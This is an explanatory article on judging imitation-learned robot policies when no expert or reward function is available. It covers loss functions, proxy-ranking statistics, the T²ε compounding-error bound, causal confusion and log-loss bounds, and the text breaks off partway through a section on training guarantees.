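# Evaluating learned policies without the expert: what imitation losses and reward distances say about task performance

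## What has to be predicted, and what the evaluator has to work with

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns to act from recordings of someone else doing the task. Engineers use it for tasks that are easier to show than to specify, such as merging into traffic, flying a helicopter or folding a shirt. The recordings are called demonstrations, and the person or controller that produced them is called the expert, who need not be especially good at the task. Training usually produces a policy, which is a rule, now nearly always a neural network, that chooses an action from what the agent observes. Evaluating a policy means predicting how well it will do the task once it acts on its own. Demonstrations are awkward to use for this because they contain the expert's actions but no scores for anyone else's.

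### An arm, 200 demonstrations and nobody to ask

Suppose an engineer wants a tabletop robot arm to pick up a ball and drop it in a basket. She has 200 demonstrations for training and another 25 held out. To record them, a person drove the arm by remote control (teleoperation) while a computer logged the camera images and commands. That person has since moved to another job, and nobody has written a reward function, a formula that scores behaviour moment by moment.

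In *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?*, Cowling (2026) studied a similar real case, in which a low-cost six-joint arm with two cameras had to find a green ball between two red ones. The dataset had 225 demonstrations at 30 frames per second, 25 of which were held out of training.

The terms here follow Santana's (2025) textbook, *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*. The state is the full situation at one moment, including the arm's joint angles, the ball's position and how slippery the ball is. The arm's sensors capture only part of the state, so strictly the policy works from observations, though most of the theory is written for states. An action is what the policy sends to the motors, here six joint commands. A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions over one attempt, and a rollout is an attempt in which the policy itself acts, so its own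 actions determine what it observes next. The horizon T is the number of decisions in an attempt. Cowling's held-out demonstrations average about 535 frames, or 18 seconds, so T would be about 535 for a policy that makes a decision at every frame. Many current policies decide less often. ACT, one of the four policies Cowling tested, outputs a block of future actions and executes 100 of them before it takes in a new image, so it makes about six decisions in the same 18 seconds.

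The return is the total reward over an attempt, and its expected value is the usual definition of how good a policy is:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t\right]$$

(Many texts also shrink later rewards by a discount factor.) If the reward is 1 when the ball lands in the basket and 0 at all other times, J(π) is the probability of success. The engineer wants to predict this probability. The success rate, which is the share of rollouts that end with the ball in the basket, estimates it.

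### What training minimises

The plainest way to get a policy from demonstrations is behavioural cloning. It cuts the recordings into M separate pairs of state and action, and then fits the policy to them by ordinary supervised learning:

$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} \ell\big(a_j, f(s_j,\theta)\big)$$

Here f is the policy's output with network weights θ, and ℓ is a loss that grows as the output gets further from the expert's action. The choice of ℓ depends mostly on the type of action.

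When a policy chooses among a few actions, such as left, right and stop, classification error is the share of recorded moments at which it picks a different action from the expert. Log loss, also known as cross-entropy, is −ln π(a|s), where π(a|s) is the probability the policy gave to the expert's action. Log loss is the finer measure. If two policies both favour the expert's action, one with probability 0.6 and the other with 0.9, they both have zero classification error, but their log losses are 0.51 and 0.11.

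For continuous actions such as joint commands, the standard loss is squared error, the squared distance between the predicted action and the recorded one, although ACT uses the absolute distance. Squared error can favor a bad action when experts vary. If the demonstrator passed an obstacle on the left half the time and on the right half the time, the prediction with the lowest squared error is the average of the two, which runs into the obstacle.

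Diffusion policies, which Chi, Xu and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Diffusion Policy*, can represent both routes and commit to one of them. Such a policy starts from random noise and cleans it up step by step into a sequence of actions. For training, the program takes a recorded action sequence A, adds noise ε of a randomly chosen level k, and has the network predict that noise given the observation O:

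$$\mathcal{L} = \mathrm{MSE}\big(\varepsilon^k,\; \varepsilon_\theta(O, A+\varepsilon^k, k)\big)$$

This denoising loss is an error in predicted noise, averaged over noise levels. The action sent to the motors results from a sequence of such predictions, ten in the real-robot experiments of Chi and colleagues.

The engineer therefore can't usefully compare the loss of a diffusion policy with the loss of an ACT policy. To get around this, Cowling runs each policy as it would run on the robot and measures action error, the mean absolute difference between the commands it outputs and the recorded ones. The mean covers all scored frames, all joints, and all steps the arm would execute before the policy takes in a new image. Even action error isn't fully comparable between policies, because errors grow with distance into the future and one policy may execute 24 steps at a time while another executes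 100.

### Learning a reward instead of a policy

Demonstrations can also be used to infer what the expert was trying to do. Inverse reinforcement learning looks for the reward function that best explains a set of demonstrated trajectories in an environment that has no reward function of its own. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can then use the inferred reward function to improve a policy by trial and error.

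Arora and Doshi (2021), in *A survey of inverse reinforcement learning*, give two main reasons for inferring a reward instead of learning a policy directly. The first is that rewards are hard to write by hand. For a car merging onto a motorway, a reward for slowing down to match the traffic may also need terms for the gaps in front and behind, each tuned against the others. The second is that a reward transfers better to new conditions. A policy is a set of reactions fitted to one set of conditions, and a small change in how the environment responds can make it useless, but the goal described by the reward usually stays the same.

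A learned reward needs evaluating too. One option is a reward distance, which measures how far the learned reward is from the true one. Another is policy suboptimality, or regret. To compute it, the evaluator trains a policy on the learned reward and subtracts its return from that of the best possible policy, measuring both returns under the true reward. Both methods require the true reward, which the engineer with the arm does not have.

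### Three gaps between a low loss and a working arm

Three gaps separate a low loss from good task performance. It helps to consider them separately because they have different causes and the engineer can measure only some of them.

| Quantity | States it covers | Point of comparison | Can the engineer get it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training loss | The 200 training demonstrations | Recorded actions | Yes, for free |
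| Held-out loss | The 25 demonstrations kept out | Recorded actions | Yes, nearly for free |
| Error at the policy's own states | States from rollouts | What the expert would have done there | No, the expert is gone |
| Task failure | Whole rollouts | Ball in the basket or not | Only by running the arm |

The gap between training loss and held-out loss is ordinary overfitting. A large network can fit 200 demonstrations almost perfectly by memorising them, and then do much worse on the other 25. More data shrinks this gap. Splitting the recordings randomly by frame would make the held-out loss look far too good, because neighbouring frames are near copies at 30 frames per second, and almost every held-out frame would have a near copy in the training set. Cowling held out whole episodes instead, and the scoring program will not run if it finds one of them in a model's training data.

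Held-out loss still describes the policy only at states that the expert reached. Write d_E for the distribution of states the expert visits and d_π for the distribution the policy visits. Held-out loss estimates the left-hand side below, and what matters on the table is the right-hand side:

$$\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_E}\big[\ell(s)\big] \quad\text{against}\quad \mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_\pi}\big[\ell(s)\big]$$

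The difference between the two distributions is called covariate shift. If the arm drifts two centimetres to the left on its way to the ball, the next image may show a scene that no demonstration contains. Recording more held-out demonstrations gives a more precise estimate of the average over the expert's states, but the engineer needs the average over the states the policy reaches. To measure that, the engineer would need to know what the expert would have done in each of those states.

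Errors of the same size can do different amounts of harm. Being a centimetre off course in mid-air does no harm if the next commands correct it, but being a centimetre off while the gripper closes can lose the ball. Recoverability, meaning how little harm one wrong action does when good actions follow it, varies enormously within a single attempt, yet an average over 535 frames gives every frame the same weight. Approaching the ball from the opposite side counts as a large error, though it may work perfectly well. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, make the general point that completing a task depends on physical effects and that a plausible action sequence is no substitute for them. Their example is a gripper that closes without securing the cup.

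The units also change at this last gap. The earlier quantities are all errors in actions (or in noise), while failure is a count of balls that missed the basket. Nothing in the demonstrations determines how many misses a given error will cause.

### How to judge a proxy

A proxy is any number used in place of task success. Testing a proxy requires measuring the true success of a set of policies and comparing it with their proxy scores. There are several ways to make this comparison, and they can give very different results.

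What a proxy must predict depends on how it will be used. Paine, Paduraru and colleagues (2020), in *Hyperparameter Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish estimating how good a policy is from picking a good one out of a set. Offline reinforcement learning means learning from logged data that include rewards, but the selection problem is much the same as in imitation learning. A proxy used only for selection can misestimate every policy's performance as long as it ranks the policies correctly.

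Spearman's rank correlation measures order. Rank the policies by the proxy and by true success, take the difference d between each policy's two ranks, and, if there are no ties, compute

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

which runs from −1 (exactly reversed) to 1 (exactly right). Pearson correlation, the more familiar one, measures instead how close the two lists come to a straight line. Selection regret looks only at the decision: the success rate of the best candidate minus that of the candidate the proxy ranks first. Paine and colleagues generalise it to regret@k, where the engineer tries out the proxy's top k candidates and keeps the best of those.

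Mean maximum rank violation comes from Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation*, who needed a way to judge simulators. Their complaint about Spearman was that swapping two policies of nearly equal success costs as much as swapping a good one and a bad one. So they weight each mistake by what is at stake. With R for true success and S for the proxy, oriented so that higher is better:

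$$V(i,j) = |R_i - R_j| \cdot \mathbf{1}\big[(S_i<S_j)\neq(R_i<R_j)\big], \qquad \mathrm{MMRV} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \max_j V(i,j)$$

The score is the average, over all policies, of the worst mis-ordering each policy takes part in. When success rates lie between 0 and 1, so does the score, and 0 is perfect.

Now suppose the engineer has five checkpoints, copies of the network's weights saved at different points of training. The numbers are invented.

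| Checkpoint | True success | Rank | Held-out action error | Rank (lowest first) | d² | Worst violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 1 | 4.2 | 2 | 1 | 0.50 |
| B | 40% | 2 | 4.0 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| C | 35% | 3 | 4.6 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 30% | 4 | 5.0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| E | 10% | 5 | 6.2 | 5 | 0 | 0 |

The squared rank differences sum to 2, so ρ = 1 − 12/120 = 0.90, which most people would consider excellent for a proxy. But the checkpoint with the lowest error is B, which succeeds 40% of the time, while A succeeds 90% of the time, so selection regret is 0.50. Mean maximum rank violation is (0.50 + 0.50)/5 = 0.20.

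A different proxy that ranks A correctly but swaps B with C also has a ρ of 0.90. Its selection regret is zero, and its mean maximum rank violation is (0.05 + 0.05)/5 = 0.02. Spearman's ρ doesn't distinguish these two proxies, though the difference matters to the engineer.

Mean maximum rank violation does separate them here, but because it is an average, it shrinks as correctly ranked policies are added. If A and B are in a pool of 50 checkpoints, with the other 48 below them and in perfect order, it falls to 1.00/50 = 0.02 and ρ rises above 0.999, while selection regret stays at 0.50. *Showing Your Offline Reinforcement Learning Work* (2021) gives a similar example with ten policies. One ranking has ρ = 0.76 but puts the true fifth-best policy on top. Another has ρ = −0.02 but ranks the best two correctly, and all its mistakes are among lower policies that nobody would deploy.

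Regret@k shows how much it helps to test a few top-ranked policies. In the table regret@2 is zero, so if the engineer can run both A and B on the arm, she loses no performance to the proxy's mistake. *Model Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021), a paper on healthcare, builds its procedure on this idea. It uses a score that takes little compute to make a shortlist, then evaluates the shortlisted policies more carefully.

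The correlation also depends on which candidates are included. Removing checkpoint E, which barely works, from the table lowers ρ from 0.90 to 0.80 and weakens the Pearson correlation between error and success from −0.71 to −0.51. (The sign is negative because lower error should go with higher success.) A study can therefore get a high correlation just by including some very poor policies.

Robotics papers now often report several of these statistics together. *H2RBench* (2026) and *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) use Pearson, Spearman and mean maximum rank violation to compare simulated with real success, and *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025) uses Pearson and mean maximum rank violation. These statistics do not measure selection regret, which is the performance the engineer loses by choosing the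 proxy's top checkpoint instead of the best one. None of them, including regret, shows whether the best checkpoint is good enough to use, because a proxy can rank five checkpoints perfectly when all five fail nine times in ten.

### The missing reward

Every statistic above needs true success rates. In research, these usually come from a simulator with a built-in reward, which many papers also use to choose the imitation learner's training settings, or hyperparameters. Hussenot, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2021) point out in *Hyperparameter Selection for Imitation Learning*, a large tuning study, that if such a reward were known, one could train on it directly instead of imitating. When a paper tunes on the true reward, its scores therefore show what the method can reach with hyperparameters chosen using information that its intended user lacks.

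*What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation* (2021) ran every checkpoint in simulation, reported the best one, and acknowledged that this is not feasible in the real world.

The engineer with the arm has no reward function, but she can see whether the ball is in the basket, and Hussenot and colleagues allow for cases where a human rater can supply such a success signal. Collecting it is slow, though. Ten checkpoints at 20 rollouts each, with a limit of 30 seconds per rollout, take up to 100 minutes of arm time, not counting the time to put the ball back, and she would have to repeat that for every training run she wants to compare. A proxy would save her most of this work. But to check that it works on her own task, she would have to do those same rollouts, so she relies on its record on other people's robots and simulators and assumes that it carries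 over to hers.

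## Reading a low imitation loss: how small errors compound

A policy that disagrees with the expert in 1% of held-out frames may do almost as well as the expert, or it may fail in most of its attempts. In 2010, Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell proved a limit on how much worse than the expert such a policy can do. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2011) restates the theorem and introduces DAgger, a training method that collects the expert's actions for states the learner reaches.

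### The T²ε bound

The theorem counts costs instead of rewards. Each step costs between 0 and 1, so J(π) here means the expected total cost over T steps, and lower is better. Let ε be the probability that the learner picks a different action from the expert, averaged over the states the expert visits. Then

$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi_E) + T^2\varepsilon$$

Held-out classification error estimates this ε. The evaluator doesn't need to know the cost function, because the bound holds for any cost in that range.

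The proof is short. Take an expert who always does the same thing in the same state, and start the learner and the expert from the same place with the same luck. As long as the learner picks the expert's actions, it passes through the expert's states, where the held-out error rate applies. If that rate is ε at every step, the chance of having erred by step t is at most tε. After the first mistake the learner may be somewhere the expert never went. The theorem assumes nothing about its behaviour there, so every remaining step may cost the full 1. The extra cost at step t is therefore at most tε, and over the episode

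$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} t\varepsilon = \frac{T(T+1)}{2}\,\varepsilon$$

That is only about half of T²ε. The rest comes from when the mistakes happen, since ε is an average over steps and the mistakes could all fall at the start, where they can affect the most steps. A learner that errs with probability Tε on the first step and never again still has an average error of ε.

This happens even in a simple task. Each episode begins at a fork. The left branch has no cost, and the right branch costs 1 at every step with no way back. The expert always goes left. The learner goes right with probability Tε and otherwise copies the expert perfectly, so its excess cost is Tε × T = T²ε. Ross and colleagues cite an example from the 2010 paper with the same arithmetic, in which the learner's cost is (1 − εT)J(π_E) + T²ε. Such examples show that ε and T alone are not enough to guarantee a smaller excess cost in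 general.

Another example, from Kääriäinen (2006), is a program that predicts a sequence, basing each prediction on the one before. The formula for the expected number of mistakes applies to a two-valued sequence, where a wrong output makes all later ones wrong until a second mistake flips them back. For 100 steps and an error rate of 1%, the formula gives about 29 mistakes. Multiplying the error rate measured with correct inputs by the number of steps would give only one.

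### One error rate, two very different losses

Suppose two tasks each last 100 steps, and a policy has an independent 1% chance of making a mistake at each step. In the first task, everything the policy does after a mistake is useless. In the second, each mistake wastes one step but does not affect later steps.

| | Mistakes are permanent | Each mistake costs one step |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out error | 1% | 1% |
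| Episodes with at least one mistake | 63% | 63% |
| Expected steps lost | 37 | 1 |
| Upper bound T²ε | 100 | 100 |

The 63% is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰. The 37 is the sum, over all 100 steps, of the chance 1 − 0.99ᵗ that the policy has erred by step t. The held-out error is the same in both columns because all the held-out frames come from before any mistake.

An imitation loss of ε bounds the loss in task performance by T²ε, so the common claim that imitation loss "does not bound" performance is literally false. But in this example the bound allows a loss of 100 steps in a 100-step episode, so it rules nothing out. The bound is informative only when ε is below 1/T.

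This condition is very demanding for the engineer's arm, which runs for 535 frames per attempt. We assume here that its commands come from a short list, so that "the same action" has a clear meaning; real joint commands are continuous and need different theory. To guarantee losing no more than 5% of an attempt, she would need an error rate of at most 0.05/535, or one frame in 10,700. Her 25 held-out demonstrations contain about 13,400 frames, so at that rate the policy could get only one of them wrong, and one error is far too few to estimate the rate reliably.

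This formula gives a much better result for a policy that makes six decisions per attempt, because T is 6. But each decision is now a block of 100 commands, and matching the expert on a whole block is harder than matching one command.

### Recoverability

The two columns differ in recoverability. Ross and colleagues write u for the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. In the first column u is as high as 100, and in the second it is 1. Their second theorem uses it:

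$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi_E) + uT\varepsilon_\pi$$

Here ε_π is the learner's error rate at the states the learner itself reaches. In the proof, the learner acts for one step and the expert for the rest, then the learner acts for two steps, then three, until it runs the whole episode. Each extension adds one learner action before the expert takes over. This adds at most u to the task loss, and only when the two disagree, so T extensions add at most uTε_π in total. If u is 1, the example gives a loss of one step, and if u is as large as T, the bound is back to T²ε.

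If the expert can recover from any mistake within a few steps, u stays small however long the episode is. An expert can do this when a car has drifted slightly within its lane, but not when a robot has knocked the ball off the table.

Demonstrations reveal little about u because a competent expert seldom makes the mistakes whose effects u measures. Even a small u doesn't guarantee good performance, because it reflects how well the expert could recover from a mistake, while the learner has to recover on its own from states it may never have seen in training. The theorem accounts for this by using the learner's error in the states it visits itself, which the engineer can't measure without the expert.

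### When cloning is forgiving

Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, connect the two theorems. Suppose the learner visits no state more than C times as often as the expert does. Its error at its own states is then at most C times the held-out error, and

$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi_E) + \min(TCu\varepsilon,\; T^2\varepsilon)$$

In the running example, the loss is at most 5 steps when u = 1 and C = 5. When u = 5 and C = 20, the first term reaches 100, so knowing u and C no longer helps bound the loss.

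They sort imitation problems into three regimes. In the easy one, the learner's class of policies includes the expert's policy, so enough data drives ε to zero and no error is left to compound. In the hard one, the learner can't represent the expert's policy exactly, and it also reaches states that the expert never visits. C is then infinite, and no method avoids the T²ε worst case without querying the expert again.

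Spencer and colleagues call the regime between these two the Goldilocks regime. The learner still can't match the expert, but the expert visits every state the learner will reach, even if only rarely. They show that in this regime a simulator can replace further questions to the expert. They run the learner in the simulator to find out which states it reaches, then give recorded frames from those states more weight in training.

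An evaluator could apply the same weights to the held-out loss:

$$\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_\pi}[\ell(s)] = \mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_E}\left[\frac{d_\pi(s)}{d_E(s)}\,\ell(s)\right]$$

The right-hand side uses only recorded frames, but estimating the weights requires rollouts, and weighting cannot compensate for states missing from the recordings. The analysis also assumes unlimited data, but there are only 200 demonstrations.

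They answer the pessimistic T² bound with experiments. They cloned experts on seven standard control benchmarks from 25 trajectories each, and the clones nearly always scored within the expert's margin of variation. On balancing a pole, both clone and expert scored the maximum of 500. The clone of a simulated hopping robot scored 3,258 against the expert's 3,554, and the clone of a simulated running robot slightly outscored its expert, 4,605 to 4,487. The clone of the four-legged "Ant" did worst, scoring 3,353 against 4,186, with very large variation between runs. Where other papers had reported weak cloning, they repeated the experiments with better optimisation and different networks and got reasonable results.

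This is good evidence that the worst case is uncommon on those benchmarks, but weaker evidence about robots taught by people. The experts were reinforcement learning agents, which another network can copy almost exactly. The clones may have done well because they made hardly any mistakes. If so, the results reveal little about how much a mistake hurts performance. Spencer and colleagues draw a similar conclusion and complain that the benchmarks are too easy to show the compounding that engineers see in practice.

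Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*, looked for compounding errors in a simulated furniture task where a robot picks up a table leg and screws it into a table top. Their diffusion policies predict 15 actions and execute the first few before taking in a new image. Executing more of them before the next image helps, and a common explanation is that fewer decisions leave fewer chances for errors to compound. If so, the advantage should shrink once the training data cover more of the states the policy reaches.

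Zeng and colleagues found that when a scripted expert acted only on what the policy could see, more demonstrations removed the benefit of executing several actions at a time. With 100 demonstrations, the policy did best when it executed four actions at a time. With 200, executing one at a time worked about as well as any other block length, and increasing the number to 1,000 changed little. Zhang and colleagues (2025) reported that longer blocks still helped on a different task, hanging up a tool, even though the policy could see everything the expert used. Zeng and colleagues suspect that the cause was a small dataset or an expert that succeeded only about 70% of the time. On their own task, compounding errors mattered much less than whether the expert acted on information the policy lacked.

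### Errors that a held-out loss rewards

The calculations so far assumed that mistakes are random and equally likely at any step. A policy can also err systematically because it has learned a rule that works on recordings but fails in use. Such a rule may lower the held-out loss.

In causal confusion, a policy relies on something that accompanies the expert's actions without causing them. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) introduces the problem with the standard example, a car with a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. In the recordings, the light predicts braking very well. A network whose input includes the dashboard can learn to brake when the light is on, and on the road it will then fail to brake for a pedestrian, because nothing has turned the light on yet. If the engineers cover the dashboard, the network has to use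 the view of the road instead.

To test the idea, they trained pairs of policies with the same architecture on the same demonstrations. One policy in each pair also received the expert's previous action. This was shown as a small number in the corner of the screen in the three Atari games, and given as an extra input in the two control tasks, where the other policy received random noise instead. All the policies had close to zero error on held-out data. The policies trained without the previous action earned rewards that approached the expert's as the number of demonstrations grew. The others needed many more demonstrations to do as well, or failed completely. In Pong, the policy that received the previous action had the lower validation loss but earned less reward.

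De Haan and colleagues found the same reversal in results that Wang and colleagues (2019) had published for two driving policies in the video game *Grand Theft Auto V*. Only one of the policies received the car's recent positions as input.

| Policy | Validation perplexity | Distance driven | Interventions | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With history | 0.834 | 145 | 2.94 | 6.49 |
| Without history | 0.989 | 269 | 1.30 | 3.38 |

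Perplexity is a function of log loss, so lower is better, but the policy with the lower perplexity drives worse. Its collision counts vary a lot between runs, as do the other policy's (6.49 ± 5.72 against 3.38 ± 2.55), but it is also worse on the other two driving measures.

De Haan and colleagues tested whether an engineer could find such a fault in the recordings, using MountainCar, in which a car has to rock back and forth to get up a hill. The two inputs that drove the expert's decisions shared 0.38 and 0.71 bits of information with its actions. The previous action, which played no part in those decisions, shared 0.65 bits. After they accounted for the previous state and action, all three figures fell below 0.03, so these measurements couldn't pick out the real causes.

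Their remedy was to train one network that could work with any subset of the inputs, then find the right subset by running the network for tens of episodes or by asking the expert. Asking the expert didn't work on the Atari games, and they suspect this is because agreement with the expert is an imperfect proxy for reward.

### Copying the previous action

*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (Wen, Lin and colleagues, 2020) studies the most common case, in which a policy sees several recent frames, infers the expert's last action from them, and repeats it. For example, suppose the expert waits at a red light for 20 seconds and then drives for 10. At 30 frames per second, the rule "repeat the last action" is wrong in only one frame out of 900, the one where the expert starts to drive. But a car that follows this rule never starts, so it stays still for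 all 300 frames after the light turns green.

Researchers gave cloned policies the last two frames on six simulated robots, hiding velocities so that a single frame wasn't enough. They then trained a small network to predict each policy's next action from its previous nine actions alone. The clone was more predictable than its expert on all six robots, with a prediction error 8 times lower on the hopping robot and 38 times lower on the humanoid. The more predictable a clone was relative to its expert, the less reward it tended to earn. One clone on a walking robot kept the knee straight until the robot fell over, and some clones on the running robot never started moving.

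Policies that saw two frames still earned more reward than single-frame policies on five of the six robots. They stayed well below the expert, though, and Wen and colleagues attribute part of that gap to copying.

Their fix is a second network that tries to recover the expert's previous action from the policy's internal features. The policy's training penalises features that make this possible, except where the information also helps with the next action. The hopping robot's results are awkward for anyone who selects by held-out loss:

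| Policy on the hopping robot | Held-out squared error (×10⁻³) | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Plain cloning, two frames | 0.89 | 293 |
| With the fix | 9.48 | 683 |

The policy with more than ten times the error earned more than twice the reward. The full method, which also limits how much information the features carry, earned 1,086, and the expert earned 1,780. A cruder version, meant to remove all information about the previous action, had the highest error, 14.62, and still earned more than plain cloning. Choosing among these three policies by lowest held-out error would therefore select the one with the lowest reward. The rank correlation between error and reward is +0.5, whereas a useful error measure would have a negative one. The comparison favours this result because the fix deliberately gives up some predictive accuracy. Error may track reward better across checkpoints from a single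 training run. Wen and colleagues report that their gains on image-based tasks were not yet significant.

Before the engineer trusts her policy's low action error, she can easily compare it with the error of a rule that repeats the previous recorded command. This rule already has a low error because recorded commands barely change from one frame to the next.

### Is it really about causes?

Spencer and colleagues reject the causal diagnosis. They point out that the learner in de Haan's experiments observes the previous action, so there is no hidden variable to mislead it. With unlimited data covering every combination of inputs, ordinary cloning would learn the right rule. In their view, the problem is covariate shift made worse by feedback, since a car that brakes once by mistake then receives its own braking as an input and keeps braking.

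De Haan's results partly support Spencer and colleagues, because some of the confused policies caught up when they had enough demonstrations. Spencer and colleagues concede that a hidden cause would do harm even with unlimited data.

The held-out loss stays low on either account, so the dispute doesn't change how to read it, but it does affect what to do next. If the trouble is thin coverage, more varied demonstrations should help, but if the expert relied on something the cameras missed, more of the same recordings won't. *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues, 2023) offers a method for deciding which inputs to hide by varying the system's starting state. The method needs neither a reward nor further questions to the expert. Under the paper's assumptions, it never hides an input the expert actually used, though the paper applies it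 only to two simple control systems.

### What has changed since

For several years, robotics researchers took these results as a reason to show policies only the latest frame or two. More recent work suggests that the warning against longer histories was too general. In *Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction*, Torne, Tang and colleagues (2025) report that recent diffusion policies often have the opposite fault of missing real dependencies between past and future actions. They train the policy to predict its past actions as well as its future ones, which is close to the reverse of Wen's fix, and report a threefold improvement for policies with long histories.

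In *Training and Evaluating Diffusion Policies with Long Context Lengths*, Agarwal, Wei and colleagues (2026) trained nearly 200 policies, varying the task, the amount of data and the network design. Longer histories did no harm on a simple lifting task, but they lowered success on two harder tasks when data were scarce. That drop shrank as data increased. One widely used design failed badly with long histories while another still worked, which may explain some of the earlier warnings. Agarwal and colleagues suspect that the failures come from overfitting to limited data, followed by worse covariate shift.

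Short histories cause other failures when the expert is human. People remember what they have just tried and how long they have been waiting, but a policy that sees only two frames has neither piece of information. In the furniture task, Zeng and colleagues saw such policies hover over the table leg, repeating alignment movements from the demonstrations without ever grasping it. Each movement was a reasonable copy of something the expert did, so comparing actions frame by frame is unlikely to expose the fault. Three rounds of expert corrections, collected from the policy's own failures, did not fix it.

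A longer history helped policies that took in new images after every two actions. On a real robot that had to shake a single pill out of a bottle, they succeeded in 10 of 20 trials with two frames of history and 18 of 20 with eight. The best two-frame policy executed eight actions at a time and succeeded in 15 trials, but with so few trials the difference between 15 and 18 could be chance. Twelve frames did worse than eight.

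So seeing more history is no longer enough reason to suspect a policy, at least with a suitable network and a few hundred demonstrations. Agarwal and colleagues note that nobody has yet rigorously tested whether diffusion policies suffer from causal confusion in de Haan's sense.

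## Which losses bound rollout performance: log loss and squared error

The T²ε theorem bounds rollout performance using the fraction of frames in which the learner picks a different action from the expert. Log loss is computed from the probability the learner assigns to the expert's action in each frame. The product of these probabilities along a demonstration is the chance that the learner, facing the same states, would have made all the expert's choices, so log loss is a good basis for a bound on rollout performance when there are only a few possible actions. Squared error, the usual loss for continuous commands, gives no such bound without extra conditions on the system, the policy or the demonstrations.

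### Adding up log loss over an episode

The probability of a trajectory τ under a policy π is a product of the policy's choices and the environment's responses:

$$P_\pi(\tau) = P(s_1)\prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi(a_t|s_t)\,P(s_{t+1}|s_t,a_t)$$

Cao and Xie (2026), in *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization*, use this product to explain why minimising log loss finds the policy that makes the recorded trajectories most probable. The environment's factors are the same for every policy, so they cancel when the expert's probability is divided by the learner's. Taking the logarithm of that ratio and averaging over the expert's trajectories leaves

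$$\mathrm{KL}(P_E\,\|\,P_\pi) = \mathbb{E}_E\Big[\sum_t -\ln \pi(a_t|s_t)\Big] - \mathbb{E}_E\Big[\sum_t -\ln \pi_E(a_t|s_t)\Big]$$

The first term on the right is the learner's log loss summed over an episode. The second is the expert's entropy, which is the log loss the expert would get for predicting its own actions. Their difference, the excess log loss, equals the KL divergence (a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ) between the expert's and the learner's distributions over whole trajectories.

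Similar distributions over trajectories imply similar returns. Let R be the range of the return, the highest possible value minus the lowest. A standard result, Pinsker's inequality, then gives

$$J(\pi_E) - J(\pi) \le R\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$$

The evaluator only needs to know the reward's range, R. For the arm, R is 1 because an attempt either succeeds or fails.

A deterministic expert allows a tighter bound. If the expert always does the same thing in the same state, and its actions come from a finite list, its entropy is zero and the learner's whole log loss is excess. Write ℓ(τ) for the learner's total log loss on demonstration τ, and L for the average of ℓ(τ) over demonstrations. A learner that samples its actions has probability e^(−ℓ(τ)) of choosing the expert's action at every state in τ. Because the exponential function is convex, averaging over demonstrations gives

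$$P(\text{whole episode matches}) = \mathbb{E}_E\big[e^{-\ell(\tau)}\big] \ge e^{-L}$$

Now start the learner and the expert in the same place with the same luck. If they agree all the way through, they earn the same return, and if they disagree anywhere, the learner loses at most R. Therefore

$$J(\pi_E) - J(\pi) \le R\,(1-e^{-L})$$

For an episode of 100 steps, the two bounds work out as follows, as shares of the return range. (Log loss is in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms.)

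| Excess log loss per step | Total over 100 steps | Largest gap, deterministic expert | Largest gap, any expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0002 nats | 0.02 | 2% | 10% |
| 0.001 nats | 0.1 | 10% | 22% |
| 0.01 nats | 1 | 63% | 71% |

A loss of 0.01 nats per step means the learner typically gives the expert's action a probability of 99%, but it still allows the learner to lose 63% of the return range.

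Many policies output their most probable action instead of sampling. Such a policy can disagree with the expert only on frames where it gave the expert's action a probability of one half or less, and each of these frames adds at least ln 2, or 0.69 nats, to the loss. The chance of any disagreement in an episode is therefore at most L/0.69. This bound is 2.9% in the first row, but it exceeds 100% in the last row and is uninformative there.

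For a given error per step, none of this improves much on T²ε. If every step can cost up to 1, then R is T, and for small losses R(1 − e^(−L)) is about T times L. Since L is T times the loss per step, the bound is about T² times the loss per step. If the engineer's arm chose its commands from a list, she would need a total loss of at most 0.051 nats per demonstration, or about 0.0001 nats per frame, to guarantee losing at most 5 percentage points of success. The T²ε theorem's limit was nearly as strict, at one wrong frame in 10,700.

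The derivation suggests a better way to use the 25 held-out demonstrations. Suppose 24 of them have almost no loss and the last contains one frame where the policy gave the recorded action a probability of 1%. That frame adds 4.6 nats of loss, which raises the average L to 0.18 and the bound on lost success to 17%. The engineer could instead compute e^(−ℓ(τ)) for each demonstration and average those. With 24 values near 1 and one of 0.01, the average would be 0.96, which gives an estimated bound of 4%. But with so few demonstrations, even if all 25 values were 1, she could be 95% confident only that the true gap was below about 11%.

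### What training can achieve

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, worked out how small training can make the error over a whole trajectory. They assume that the expert is deterministic, that the learner chooses from a finite set Π of policies, and that the expert's own policy is in that set. The learner picks the policy with the lowest total log loss on n independent demonstrations. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

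$$J(\pi_E) - J(\pi) \le 8R\,\frac{\ln(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

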